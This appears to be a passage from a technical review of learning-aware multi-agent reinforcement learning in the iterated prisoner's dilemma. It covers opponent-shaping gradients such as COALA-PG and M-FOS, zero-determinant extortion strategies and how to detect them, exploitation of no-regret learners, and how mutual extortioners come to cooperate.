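Discounting can make the co-player's reaction count for too little, even when it falls within the episode. In the coin-flip game, with the discount factor of 0.99 that Weis and colleagues used, tit-for-tat earns about 59 discounted points and constant defection earns about 10. Below about 0.90, constant defection again earns more, because the agent gives too little weight to rewards after round 10.

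Short rollouts have a similar effect. Over the first 15 rounds of the coin-flip game, both policies earn exactly 10 points. PPI, the planning method of Weis and colleagues, simulates 15 rounds ahead, so at the start of this game its simulations would show no difference between the two. By round 8, they would include more of the co-player's response. A critic can estimate the value of rounds beyond the rollout, but only if it has learned what follows cooperation, and a critic trained on an agent that always defects has no examples of this. When Weis and colleagues trained A2C against their frozen network, they computed advantages using all the observed rewards up to the end of the episode, so the advantages did not rely on the critic's estimates of later rewards.

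Too little exploration is harder to fix. Suppose the agent has learned to defect and cooperates by accident in 1% of rounds. The co-player uses the belief rule from the previous section. In the 10 coin-flip rounds, it sees about five responses to its own cooperation and four or five to its own defection. The co-player benefits from cooperating only if this raises the agent's probability of cooperating by more than 0.5. If the agent never cooperates after the co-player defects, the co-player would have to see at least four cooperative responses out of five to conclude that it does. This happens by accident about once in 20 million games. In practically every other game, the agent's accidental cooperation loses it a point and doesn't change what the co-player does, so training pushes the agent further towards defection. Tit-for-tat would earn 95, but the agent can't reach it through small changes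 that each raise its score.

A co-player that adapts gradually provides more of a learning signal. Meulemans and colleagues checked the exact gradient for an agent that always defects, in a group that includes naive learners. When they used the agent's five cooperation probabilities directly as parameters, only one had a non-zero gradient: the probability of cooperating after the agent had defected and the co-player had cooperated. Raising this probability rewards cooperative co-players, and a naive learner shifts its own probabilities slightly in response to even a small reward. The other four gradients were zero because an agent that never cooperates never reaches the two outcomes in which it has just cooperated, and cooperating at the start or after mutual defection offers no immediate advantage.

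Even this signal can vanish if the policy is parameterized by log-odds, as neural network policies usually are. The gradient is then multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the probability of cooperating. This factor falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.01, and to 0 at p = 0. Meulemans and colleagues therefore started their defecting agents with a cooperation probability of about 1%. An experimenter who starts from a trained defector would need to check how close its cooperation probabilities are to zero before concluding that it has no incentive to change.

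The same factor is small when a co-player is nearly certain of its beliefs. With two possible roles, the sensitivity of a Bayesian observer's belief b to new evidence is b(1 − b), which is close to 0 when b is near 0 or 1. D-BOS therefore mixes a little uniform uncertainty into the beliefs in some runs, and it can ignore stretches of play that end in near-certainty. Under the belief rule for the prisoner's dilemma, one further observation after n earlier ones moves the estimate by less than 1/(n + 2). Early moves therefore influence the estimate most, and they also leave the most rounds in which to benefit from that influence.

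### Co-players that update between episodes

If a co-player learns by changing its weights after each episode, the agent has to count rewards across several episodes. One way to do this is to differentiate through the updates. The co-player's probabilities in the second episode depend on what it learned in the first, and therefore on θ, so the sum that dropped out of the single-episode gradient now stays in. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses this to derive Meta-MAPG, whose gradient has separate terms for the agent's current policy, its own future learning and its peers' learning. In the paper's ablation, an agent trained without the peer term couldn't properly exploit the other agent's learning, and one trained without the own-learning term couldn't adjust its policy effectively to the changes it anticipated.

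In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) tested how each term separately affects which equilibrium the agents reach. In Stag Hunt, two players do best by hunting a stag together, but hunting hare alone is safer. Ordinary policy gradients reached the cooperative equilibrium from 27.0% of the 441 starting points on a grid, and full Meta-MAPG from 42.6%. Based on ablations, the researchers attributed the gain to the peer term. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, methods with the peer term succeeded in 32–37% of runs, compared with 8% for both the ordinary gradient and the version with only the own-learning term.

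At an equilibrium, an agent can't improve its payoff by changing its own policy, so the own-learning correction is zero. But its payoff also depends on what the co-player does, so it can still gain by influencing the co-player's next update. The peer term, which accounts for this influence, therefore moves the point at which learning stops away from the original game's equilibrium. Shcherbinin and colleagues recommend switching the peer term off once the agents are near the desired outcome, though doing so made no detectable difference in Stag Hunt (42.5% versus 41.25%). Their proof that the term helps assumes that it points towards the target equilibrium, which need not be true in other games.

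Differentiating through many updates can also fail numerically, because each update may amplify small changes in the previous one. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a learning rule over lifetimes of 100 matches, against co-players that included naive learners updating after every match. To keep the gradient from exploding, they added random noise to each of the agent's updates and reinforced the changes that led to higher value in later matches. This method applies the policy gradient to whole updates instead of single moves. As a baseline, they compared each lifetime with three others that started from the same policies.

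### When the co-player learns from a batch

Because a single game is too noisy to learn from, naive learners usually average their gradients over a batch of B parallel games before they update. Meulemans and colleagues derived the correct policy gradient for this case and called the method COALA-PG. The agent and the naive learner play M successive episodes of T rounds in each of B parallel games. The naive learner updates after each episode, the agent only after the last one. The agent's objective is the total reward averaged over the B games, and the theorem states that the gradient is

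$$\nabla\bar J=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{b=1}^{B}\sum_{l=1}^{MT}\nabla\log\pi(a_l^b\mid h_l^b)\left(\frac1B\sum_{l'=l}^{m_lT}r_{l'}^{b}+\frac1B\sum_{b'=1}^{B}\sum_{l'=m_lT+1}^{MT}r_{l'}^{b'}\right)\right]$$

The index l counts rounds across all episodes, and mₗ is the number of the episode that contains round l. The first sum inside the large brackets covers the rest of the current episode in the same game, and the second covers all later episodes in all B games.

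The proof treats the whole batch as one large game. The ordinary policy gradient then multiplies the term for each action by all later rewards in all games, averaged over the batch. But until the naive learner updates, an action in one game can't affect the rewards in another, so those rewards contribute zero on average and the proof drops them.

An agent that applied the ordinary formula to each game separately would need three corrections. It would have to average the returns from later episodes over the whole batch, because the naive learner carries what it learns from each game into all of them. It would also have to sum the gradient terms of the B games instead of averaging them, and divide the return from the current episode by B.

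The division is necessary because the naive learner averages its update over B games. One action affects only one of those games, so it changes the update by an amount proportional to 1/B. That change affects every game in the next episode, so the agent's average benefit per game is also proportional to 1/B. The action's immediate effect falls on only one game, so it too is weighted by 1/B in the average. The two effects are therefore on the same scale, and adding them over B games keeps the total from shrinking as the batch grows.

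Meulemans and colleagues used a batch of 16 games in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that cooperating once loses the agent 1 point now, but would gain it 3 points later if the naive learner trained on this game alone. With the full batch, the later gain is about 3/16 of a point in each game. COALA-PG gives the action a weight of −1/16 + 3/16 = 2/16, and 16 such actions, one in each game, add up to 2, so the agent learns to cooperate more. Without dividing the immediate loss by the batch size B, the weight is −1 + 3/16, or about −0.8, and the agent learns to cooperate less. The gain from training on one game alone would have to exceed 16 points to make this weight positive.

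Meulemans and colleagues find this error in M-FOS, an earlier method for shaping learners. Its update averages later returns over the batch but doesn't divide the current return by B, so it gives the current episode too much weight. One sentence in their account of the experiments can be read as saying that M-FOS favours future returns, but their formulas and measurements both show the opposite. In the measurements, the part of the M-FOS gradient that came from future episodes was very small compared with the part from the current one, while COALA-PG kept the two in balance. Meulemans and colleagues had to reconstruct the M-FOS rule from its public code because the original paper doesn't explain how to handle the batch.

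In training against naive learners over 20 episodes of 10 rounds each, COALA-PG agents first steered the learners towards cooperation, then exploited them in the later episodes. M-FOS agents defected from the start and earned considerably less. Agents that treated each game separately performed the same as M-FOS, as expected, since both rules give later episodes about the same small share of the weight. All the methods used the same network. COALA-PG agents also earned more in CleanUp-lite, a grid game in which players must clean a river before apples will grow.

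Discounting matters more over this longer horizon. Meulemans and colleagues used a discount factor of 1 for the learning-aware agents. At 0.99, rewards in the last of the 20 episodes would have counted for only about 15% as much as rewards at the start. The researchers divided by B only when computing the advantages, not in the critic's training target, because with large batches the division would have left the current episode with almost no influence on the critic.

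The ordinary gradient needs no such correction when the co-player adapts in context. Each parallel game has its own copy of the co-player's memory, which responds only to that game. An action therefore has its full effect within its own game and doesn't affect the others, so a larger batch only reduces the noise. Meulemans and colleagues used the ordinary gradient for this reason whenever their learning-aware agents played one another. For the same reason, Weis and colleagues could train against their frozen network with standard A2C, using batches of 2,048 games, without weakening the shaping signal.

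## Training an exploiter and recognising extortion

An exploiter trains against a single target, frozen or still learning, to maximise only its own reward. If the target adapts, the exploiter can earn more than it would by always defecting if it rewards cooperation just enough to keep the target cooperating. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a player can impose such terms with a memory-one policy. Experimenters can use their result to look for extortion in a trained agent.

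### Fixing the relation between two payoffs

Suppose an agent is to earn χ times as much as its co-player, counting from the 0 that mutual defection pays. The number χ is the extortion factor. After each round, the agent subtracts χ times the co-player's payoff from its own and multiplies the result by a small positive constant φ. If it cooperated in that round, it adds 1. The total is its probability of cooperating in the next round. For χ = 3 and φ = 0.1, this gives:

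| Last round, agent's move first | Agent's payoff | Co-player's payoff | Agent's minus 3 × co-player's | Probability of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| Only the co-player defected | −1 | 2 | −7 | 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 |
| Only the agent defected | 2 | −1 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To see why this works, let xₜ be the agent's probability of cooperating in round t, and let uₜ and vₜ be the expected payoffs of the agent and the co-player, all averaged over the possible histories. The rule then means that

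$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\varphi\,(u_t-\chi v_t)$$

When we add this up over T rounds, all the x terms cancel except the first and the last:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t-\chi\sum_{t=1}^{T}v_t=\frac{x_{T+1}-x_1}{\varphi}$$

The right-hand side lies between −1/φ and 1/φ no matter how the co-player plays. So with φ = 0.1, the agent's expected total over 100 rounds differs from three times the co-player's by at most 10 points. In an endless game, the difference per round shrinks to zero.

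Press and Dyson proved the relation using determinants. The player's policy sets one of these determinants to zero, so such policies are called zero-determinant strategies. Extortion is one use of them. Press and Dyson showed that a player can also use them to fix the co-player's score, whatever the co-player does.

The constant φ determines how strongly the agent reacts to a single round. It can't exceed 1/(1 + 2χ), which is 1/7 here, or one of the probabilities would fall below 0. At φ = 1/7 the agent's choice depends only on the co-player's last move. It cooperates with probability 5/7 if the co-player cooperated, and never if the co-player defected. Tit-for-tat belongs to the same family, with χ = 1 and φ = 1/3.

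### What the extortioner can earn

With the payoffs used here, the policy in the table amounts to adding 0.3 if the agent itself cooperated in the last round and 0.5 if the co-player did. If the co-player cooperates in a share k of all rounds, the agent's own share c must satisfy c = 0.3c + 0.5k, so c = 5k/7. The long-run payoffs per round are then:

$$\text{agent: }2k-c=\tfrac{9}{7}k\qquad\qquad\text{co-player: }2c-k=\tfrac{3}{7}k$$

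The co-player's payoff rises with its own cooperation, so its best response is to always cooperate, which earns it 3/7 a round and the extortioner 9/7. This is a bad deal for the co-player, but better than the 0 it would get by defecting. Press and Dyson therefore conclude that a player that merely adapts to improve its own score does best to give in to the extortion.

A larger factor makes the split more unequal. Against full cooperation, the extortioner earns 3χ/(1 + 2χ) and the co-player earns 3/(1 + 2χ), so a factor of 10 gives them about 1.43 and 0.14. As the factor grows, the extortioner's payoff approaches 1.5. No strategy can earn more than that from a co-player that accepts no less than the 0 it can secure by defecting. Such a co-player needs 2c − k to be at least 0, so the agent must cooperate at least half as often as the co-player does. The agent's payoff, 2k − c, is then at most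 1.5k.

A higher extortion factor also requires a more patient co-player. Under the simple policy above, a co-player that cooperates loses 1 point now and gains 10/7 of a point in the next round, so it complies only if its discount factor is above 0.7. With an extortion factor of 10 and φ again at its maximum, the threshold rises to 0.875. If the co-player has to learn to cooperate within a limited time, an exploiter may therefore earn more with a moderate extortion factor, which gives the co-player a stronger incentive to cooperate.

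Extortion pays only if the target responds to it. The next table compares three policies for the agent, giving its own long-run payoff first:

| Agent's policy | Co-player always cooperates | Co-player flips coins | Co-player plays its best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 2, −1 | 1, −0.5 | 0, 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |
| Extortion, factor 3 | 1.29, 0.43 | 0.64, 0.21 | 1.29, 0.43 |

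Against a co-player with a fixed cooperation rate k, constant defection earns 2k and extortion earns only 9k/7. Extortion therefore earns more only if the co-player cooperates at least 56% more often with an extortioner than with a constant defector.

Many co-players can't be moved that far. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2024), in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, ran a tournament of 204 strategies with a different set of payoffs. An extortion policy with factor 2 outscored its opponent in 85% of its matches but came 200th by total score, because about 65% of its rounds were mutual defection. Beating a co-player is therefore a poor measure of an exploiter's success. The top-ranked strategies extorted some of the weaker opponents and cooperated with one another.

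### Exploiting a frozen in-context learner

In Step 2, Weis and colleagues trained a new agent only against their frozen network. The new agent earned about 0.9 a round with PPI, their planning method, and about 1.25 with A2C. They describe the PPI agent as an extortioner that forces the frozen network into unfair cooperation.

The A2C agent could earn 1.25 a round only if its co-player got 0.5 or less, so it must have taken at least two and a half times as much as its target. A payoff of 0.9 doesn't show which player earned more, because the co-player could have earned anything from −0.45 to 1.05. The case for extortion by PPI therefore rests on the two players' payoff curves, in which the exploiter takes the larger share. An average of 0.9 is also less than two steady cooperators would each get, perhaps because the frozen network needs some rounds to adapt to its co-player. Playing tit-for-tat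 against the same network would be a useful control. If tit-for-tat also earned 0.9, the exploiter would have gained nothing from extortion.

The results also don't show that A2C is the better exploiter. Each new agent faced a network trained with the agent's own algorithm, so the PPI network may have been harder to exploit, as Weis and colleagues acknowledge. Training each kind of exploiter against each frozen network could separate the two explanations.

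The curves within the episode also differ in shape. The PPI exploiter's curve looks like regular extortion, while the A2C exploiter's is irregular, which Weis and colleagues take as a sign of a complex adversarial strategy. A frozen network is a fixed function of the history, and an unusual sequence of moves may push its memory into a state it never reached in training. It might then keep cooperating even when defecting would earn it more. An exploiter that finds such a sequence exploits a flaw in one network, whereas extortion should work on any patient enough co-player that looks for its best response.

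This suggests playing the exploiter, without further training, against frozen networks from other random seeds, a test that Weis and colleagues do not report. Extortion should still work against most of them, but an exploiter that relies on an adversarial sequence will probably fail, and its payoff should drop sharply. A payoff that stays above 1.5 for a long stretch would be another warning sign, because the target must then be earning less than it could secure by defecting.

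### Exploiting learners that change their weights

Meulemans and colleagues also found extortion on the slower timescale. In their simplest experiment, both players used memory-one policies in an endless, discounted game, so they could calculate all gradients exactly. The learning-aware agent trained against randomly initialised naive learners and accounted for how its play would change their updates. Over 32 random seeds, such agents learned to extort the naive learners, even when they started from almost pure defection. However, because the gradients were exact, the agents did not face the exploration problem that they would face if they learned from sampled games.

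To check whether the learned policies were extortion, Meulemans and colleagues searched for the values of χ and φ that brought the formula closest to each policy. Policies from 64 training runs fitted much better than 64 random ones. The researchers did not expect a perfect fit, because the formula assumes no discounting and because their agents also earned rewards while the naive learner was still learning. However, random policies are a weak baseline, and tit-for-tat fits the formula perfectly without being extortion. A good fit is therefore evidence of extortion only if χ is also above 1 and the payoffs are split unequally.

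The neural networks trained with COALA-PG, by contrast, exploited each naive learner in the later of their 20 episodes together. This timing makes sense because the learner's reaction to the last episodes comes too late to hurt the agent. A fixed extortion policy has no such final phase. A single extortion factor fitted to all 20 episodes would average a fairly generous opening with a harsh ending, so it wouldn't accurately describe either phase.

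Unequal payoffs alone are not enough to establish extortion. The M-FOS agents defected from the start, so any advantage they had over the naive learner came from cooperation that it had not yet given up. An extortioner's target has a reason to keep cooperating, and can even be better off for having met the extortioner. In CleanUp-lite, the river-cleaning game, naive learners did more of the cleaning than the COALA-PG agents did, but still earned more on average than naive learners paired with agents trained by the other methods.

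A policy can be extortionate even when it earns low payoffs, just as high payoffs can come from a policy that isn't. Meulemans and colleagues trained two agents against each other with a version of LOLA that anticipated 20 of the co-player's learning steps. Both agents ended with low rewards, as if they had learned to defect. The researchers then froze one policy and trained a new naive learner against it. The new learner learned to cooperate on unfair terms, which showed that the frozen policy was extortionate. The original agents had earned low rewards because each was trying to extort the other.

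### Diagnosing an exploiter

An experimenter who can't read the exploiter's policy directly can estimate it from play. Knight and colleagues count how often the agent cooperates after each of the four outcomes, then subtract 1 from the first two frequencies. The result is a list of four numbers, which they approximate as closely as possible by

$$\alpha\,(\text{agent's payoffs})+\beta\,(\text{co-player's payoffs})$$

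where both payoffs are measured from the level of mutual defection. The estimated factor is −β/α, and the sum of the squared errors shows how far the agent is from any policy that enforces such a relation. Applied to the payoffs used here, the method gives:

| Policy | Estimated factor | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Extortion, factor 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 |
| Always defect | −2 | 0 |
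| Always cooperate | 0 | 1.33 |
| Pavlov | no finite value | 1.33 |

Constant defection fits perfectly because it also enforces a linear relation, in which the defector earns 2 points for every point the co-player loses. The negative slope distinguishes it from extortion, under which the two payoffs rise together. The factor alone can also mislead. Pavlov has a factor of 16 with the payoffs that Knight and colleagues used, but its error of 1.24 rules out extortion.

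Knight and colleagues recovered the factors of known extortion policies almost exactly, such as 3.002 for a policy designed to have a factor of 3. They had plenty of data, with 60 matches of 2,000 rounds for each pair of strategies in their first validation. Twenty rounds are far too few. In one of their examples, a policy that cooperates half the time after only its opponent defected cooperated in just one of five such rounds, and the estimated policy no longer met the definition of extortion. If the exploiter is frozen, pooling many episodes fixes this problem.

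More data won't help if some outcomes never occur. This problem arises when extortion succeeds, because if the co-player always cooperates, we never see how the agent would respond to defection. Knight and colleagues fill such gaps with the agent's overall cooperation rate. For the factor-3 extortioner facing a constant cooperator, that rate is 5/7, and the method would then give a factor of only 1.6, with an error of 0.57. Making the co-player defect at random in a few rounds is better, because the agent then has to respond. Knight and colleagues also mention noise as a way to deal with missing outcomes.

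A simpler check, which needs no estimate of the policy, is to play the frozen exploiter against scripted co-players with different cooperation rates and plot its average payoff against theirs. For an extortion policy, the points lie on a line through the origin with slope χ. The slope is 1 for tit-for-tat and −2 for constant defection. If the points don't lie near any line, the exploiter is not enforcing a fixed split. It may, for example, use its memory to recognise each co-player and choose a different policy for it.

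Tests should also compare the exploiter's payoff against its training target with a constant defector's payoff against the same target. If constant defection earns as much, the target isn't adapting enough for extortion to matter. Finally, the payoffs should be plotted round by round, since averages hide the order of events. In regular extortion, the target gradually learns to cooperate, and the payoffs then settle into a stable, unequal split. A late jump in the exploiter's payoff, paired with a fall in the target's, points instead to an exploiter that builds up cooperation and then defects to take advantage of it.

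### What a no-regret learner can lose

The bound of 1.5 depends on the target earning at least what it could secure by defecting. Regret, a concept from learning theory, is a more general measure of how well a target protects itself. It is how much more a learner would have earned by playing the best single action in every round, with the other player's moves held fixed. A no-regret algorithm keeps the average regret per round close to zero in long games.

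Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, asked how much another player, the "optimizer", can earn from a no-regret learner. They compared this with the Stackelberg value, which is what the optimizer would get in a single round if it first announced its strategy, possibly a random one, and the learner then chose a best response.

In the prisoner's dilemma the Stackelberg value is 0, because the learner's best response to any announced probability of cooperation is to defect. A no-regret learner that chooses between cooperating and defecting in each round can't be extorted either. Suppose it cooperated with the factor-3 extortioner for 100 rounds and earned about 43 points. Had it defected against the same moves, it would have earned 143, so its regret is 100. To keep its regret low, it has to defect in almost every round. It therefore also forgoes the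 gains from cooperation, because regret is calculated without considering how the other player would have reacted.

The learners in the experiments above can be extorted because they respond to the exploiter's reactions. A naive learner compares policies for a whole episode, and the return from each policy includes the effect of the exploiter's replies. The theory still applies if we treat an episode as one round of a larger game, in which an action is a complete policy for the episode. The optimizer's best announcement is then close to an extortion policy with a very high factor, and in long episodes the Stackelberg value approaches 1.5 per round of play.

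Deng and colleagues prove that an optimizer can get arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner if none of the learner's actions is dominated by the others. The optimizer plays its Stackelberg strategy in every round, adjusted slightly so that the intended response is clearly better for the learner than any alternative. Every other response then adds to the learner's regret, so the learner can choose these responses in only a vanishing share of the rounds.

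Whether the optimizer can earn more depends on the learner's algorithm. Many common methods, including multiplicative weights, are mean-based: they nearly always play an action whose total past reward is among the highest. Deng and colleagues construct a game in which this habit is expensive. The optimizer chooses the row and the learner the column, ε is a small positive number, and the optimizer's payoff comes first:

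| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, ε | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer would benefit from playing Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if it announces Bottom with a probability above one half, the learner does better by playing Middle. If the probability is one half or less, the optimizer's expected payoff against Right is at most 0. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

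Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds, with ε = 0.01, and the learner always plays the action with the highest total so far. The optimizer plays Top for 500 rounds. The learner settles on Left, whose total reaches 5, while the total for Middle falls to −500 and that for Right stays at 0. Then the optimizer switches to Bottom. Left loses its lead after about five rounds, and the learner moves to Right. Middle would now earn the learner 1 point a round, but its total takes the remaining 495 rounds to climb back to 0. During those rounds the optimizer collects 2 points a round, for a total of about 990.

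The learner has almost no regret in this example, because it earned about 0 and no single column would have earned more over the whole game. Its mistake is visible only in the rounds in which it played Right. The optimizer played Bottom in nearly all of them, so switching to Middle in just those rounds would have gained the learner about 495 points.

Swap regret measures this kind of loss as the amount the learner could have gained by replacing each of its actions, every time it was played, with another of its choice. A no-swap-regret algorithm keeps this gain close to zero per round. Deng and colleagues prove that an opponent can earn no more than the Stackelberg value against such an algorithm, apart from an amount that becomes negligible in long games.

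The proof groups the rounds by the learner's action. For each action b, the frequencies of the optimizer's actions in those rounds form a mixed strategy. If b were clearly worse than some other reply to this mixture, the learner could gain by swapping b for that reply, so b must be close to a best response in all but a negligible share of the rounds. The optimizer could then have obtained the same pairing of mixture and b by announcing the mixture as its strategy, and the Stackelberg value is by definition the most it can get that way. Since this limit holds for every group of rounds, it holds for the average over the game.

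The same cap holds against ordinary no-regret learners in two special cases. In constant-sum games, the learner loses whatever the optimizer gains, so low regret is enough to protect the learner. If the learner has only two actions, low regret implies low swap regret, because the gain from exchanging the two actions is the sum of the gains from always playing one and always playing the other. The example above therefore needed a third column.

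Policy gradient learners and in-context learners have no such guarantee, so the cap needn't hold for them. The COALA-PG agents build up cooperation and then exploit it, much as the optimizer switches from Top to Bottom. Both strategies rely on a learner that is slow to abandon what used to work. Deng and colleagues show that finding the best plan against a mean-based learner is a control problem, where the state is the learner's running totals for its actions and the optimizer steers these totals through its own moves. They left open how to solve the problem in general.

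Later work has tested the Stackelberg benchmark in other settings. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) extends it to learners with private information, whose best action depends on a context that varies from round to round. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) shows that the guarantee can fail with several learners. In its example, an optimizer facing two no-regret learners earns less than its Stackelberg value. The optimizer can still secure a related value, calculated by assuming that the learners coordinate their replies in a correlated equilibrium, where they may act on shared signals.

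*Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) uses the benchmark to define Stackelberg regret, the amount by which the optimizer's payoff falls short of the Stackelberg value. Weis and colleagues' exploiters fell short of the long-episode value of 1.5 by about 0.25 a round with A2C and 0.6 with PPI. An experimenter can report this regret alongside the raw payoff to show how much room for exploitation remains.

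An exploiter must also discover its best strategy by playing, which can take far longer than carrying it out. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) shows that an optimizer can find the Stackelberg strategy against any no-regret learner, but the number of rounds may grow exponentially with the number of best responses it has to observe. The paper describes a game in which the search takes a manageable number of rounds against any no-swap-regret learner but exponentially many against mean-based learners. Mean-based learners can therefore be much harder to figure out for an optimizer that doesn't yet know the game, even though they can concede more to one that does. So a failed attempt to train an exploiter is weak evidence that the target is safe.

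## From mutual extortion to cooperation in a mixed population

Extortion works on a co-player that gives in, but when two extortioners meet, each waits for the other to give in. Suppose both play the factor-3 policy with φ = 0.1 and both cooperate in the first round. This policy always defects after mutual defection, so once both players defect, they defect in every later round. On average, this happens after about six rounds, when each has earned 5 points, and neither earns anything afterwards. The long-run result follows from the payoff relations alone, because each player ensures that it earns three times as much as the other, which is possible only if both earn 0.

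### Why leaving mutual defection pays

If the first player changes its policy while the second keeps extorting, the second still earns three times as much as the first, so the first gets a quarter of their joint payoff. That joint payoff is 2 when both cooperate, 1 when only one does, and 0 when both defect. The first player therefore earns a positive amount as long as it keeps cooperating occasionally. If it always cooperates, the joint payoff is 12/7 a round and it earns 3/7.

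The same reasoning applies to the second player, which raises a difficulty. The table gives the long-run payoffs when each player either keeps extorting or gives in completely, with the first player's payoff first:

| | Second player keeps extorting | Second player always cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| **First player keeps extorting** | 0, 0 | 9/7, 3/7 |
| **First player always cooperates** | 3/7, 9/7 | 1, 1 |

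Game theorists call this structure chicken. A player should yield if the other holds out, but hold out if the other yields, because holding out then earns 9/7 instead of 1. If these were the only two policies, we would expect one player to yield and the other to keep extorting it, so the gain from yielding does not explain why both would yield.

### Why both may yield

A gradient learner doesn't choose between these two policies, however. It changes its cooperation probabilities a little at a time, and so does its co-player. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, derive the gradient for players that look only at the co-player's last move. Such a player cooperates with probability p if the co-player cooperated and with probability q if it defected. The difference r = p − q is the player's degree of reciprocity. In an endless game with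 the payoffs used here, the gradient of the player's average payoff u is

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial p}=\frac{(2r'-1)(qr'+q')}{(1-rr')^2}\qquad\qquad\frac{\partial u}{\partial q}=\frac{(2r'-1)(1-q'-pr')}{(1-rr')^2}$$

where the primes mark the co-player's values. Only the factor 2r′ − 1 can be negative. The player therefore gains by cooperating more whenever the co-player's degree of reciprocity is above one half, the same threshold as when only the next round counts.

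Every extortioner meets this condition. The version of the factor-3 policy that looks only at the co-player's last move has p = 5/7 and q = 0, so its degree of reciprocity is 5/7. For a general factor χ, the degree of reciprocity is (χ + 2)/(2χ + 1), which falls towards one half as χ grows but always stays above it. An extortioner therefore pushes a gradient learner towards cooperation, even if the learner is also an extortioner.

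If two identical players follow this gradient at the same speed, p and q change in the ratio q to 1 − p, which keeps q² + (1 − p)² constant. From p = 5/7 and q = 0, both policies move along a quarter circle to p = 1 and q = 2/7. The players then always reciprocate cooperation and forgive two defections in seven, a policy known as generous tit-for-tat, and each earns 1 a round. Their degree of reciprocity never falls below 0.59 on the way, so neither would have gained by holding out. In the chicken table, a player gains by holding out only because the other yields by cooperating unconditionally, so that the other's degree of reciprocity is 0.

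The same calculation shows that this process can fail if the extortioners are too harsh or learn at very different speeds. If the extortion factor is above about 4.6, the degree of reciprocity drops to one half before the players reach full cooperation, and learning stops. Two extortioners with a factor of 10 stop learning when each cooperates in only 16% of rounds. If one player learns much faster than the other, it in effect faces a fixed extortioner. By the time the faster player's p reaches 1, its q has risen to 0.56, so its degree of reciprocity is 0.44 and the slower player gains by defecting more.

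### Extortioners trained against each other

Meulemans and colleagues found the transition from mutual extortion to cooperation in the version of the game they could solve exactly. They trained memory-one agents against naive learners until the agents became extortioners, then trained two of them against each other. Over 32 random seeds, the extortion policies turned into cooperative ones. They report the same result for an agent playing against itself but don't show the data.

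In this second phase, the agents followed the ordinary gradient, with no term for the co-player's learning. The same update leads randomly initialised learners to mutual defection. The outcome differs here because the agents start as extortioners, whose degree of reciprocity is above one half, whereas a random policy's is 0 on average. Meulemans and colleagues use this result to explain why an earlier training schedule for M-FOS worked. That schedule began with naive co-players and gradually switched to self-play, so the agents could learn to extort before they met one another.

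In their Step 3, Weis and colleagues ran the corresponding experiment with neural networks. They trained two of the exploiters that had learned to extort a frozen network against each other. With PPI, the exploiters became more cooperative across training, over ten random seeds. Play also became more cooperative within a single episode. Two memory-one extortioners would instead lock into defection within a few rounds, so these networks must also have been adapting to each other. Weis and colleagues conclude that each exploiter shapes the other's in-context learning, and that the weight updates then reinforce the resulting cooperation.

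The A2C exploiters were less reliable. They also moved towards cooperation at first, but on some of the five seeds they later fell back into mutual defection. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, and the more specific cause may be drift. Once both players always cooperate, no defections occur, so the probability of cooperating after one no longer affects the payoff. In the formula above, the gradient for q is exactly 0 when both players have p = 1. Random changes can then make the networks too likely to cooperate after a defection, and when their reciprocity falls below one half, defecting gives the higher payoff again. An experimenter could test this by forcing a few defections at regular points in training and checking whether the response to them weakens before cooperation collapses.

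### The recipe with half tabular agents

The Step 3 agents needed a curriculum in which they first learned to extort and then played each other. In Step 4, Weis and colleagues dropped the curriculum and trained the learners in a single stage. Each learner plays half its episodes against another learner and half against a random tabular agent, and has to infer which kind it faces from how its opponent plays.

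Across ten random seeds, learners trained with either PPI or A2C ended up cooperating with one another. Before training had converged (after 8 of the 30 phases of PPI and 70,000 iterations of A2C), they tried to extort each other at the start of an episode and cooperated more later on. The learners mostly defected against tabular agents that did not behave like tit-for-tat. The training method therefore produces agents that cooperate with co-players that make cooperation worthwhile and exploit many of the others.

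The games against tabular agents may also prevent the drift that could have undone Step 3, because they keep giving the learner defections to respond to. But in the A2C runs, the bonus for random actions was also ten times larger in Step 4 than in Step 3, and random defections would also give the learner practice in responding. Running Step 3 with the larger bonus would show how much of the stability comes from the pool.

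Two ablations, each removing one part of the recipe, ended in mutual defection with both algorithms. In the first, the researchers removed the tabular agents, leaving the familiar baseline of learners trained only against one another. For PPI, they also replaced the pretraining data, which came from games between tabular agents, with random sequences of actions. This makes the PPI result harder to interpret, because players in random sequences never respond to each other, so the network initially predicts that cooperation will achieve nothing. The A2C version has no pretraining, so it isolates the effect of the pool.

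The second ablation kept the tabular agents but gave the learner its co-player's identity at the start of each episode. The learner received the log-probability of each action in all five situations if the co-player was a tabular agent, and a row of zeros if it was another learner. It could then work out its reply to a tabular agent without inferring anything from play. It could also treat games against other learners as a separate task and behave in them as though the tabular agents did not exist, which probably explains why the two ablations end the same way.

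Weis and colleagues searched over learning rates and other A2C settings for each experiment and reported the best-performing ones. They list settings for the four steps but none for the ablations. If the ablated runs used settings tuned for the mixed pool, tuning could account for part of the contrast. It is less likely to explain all of it, because PPI used one fixed set of values throughout and gave the same pattern.

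### A pool of naive and learning-aware agents

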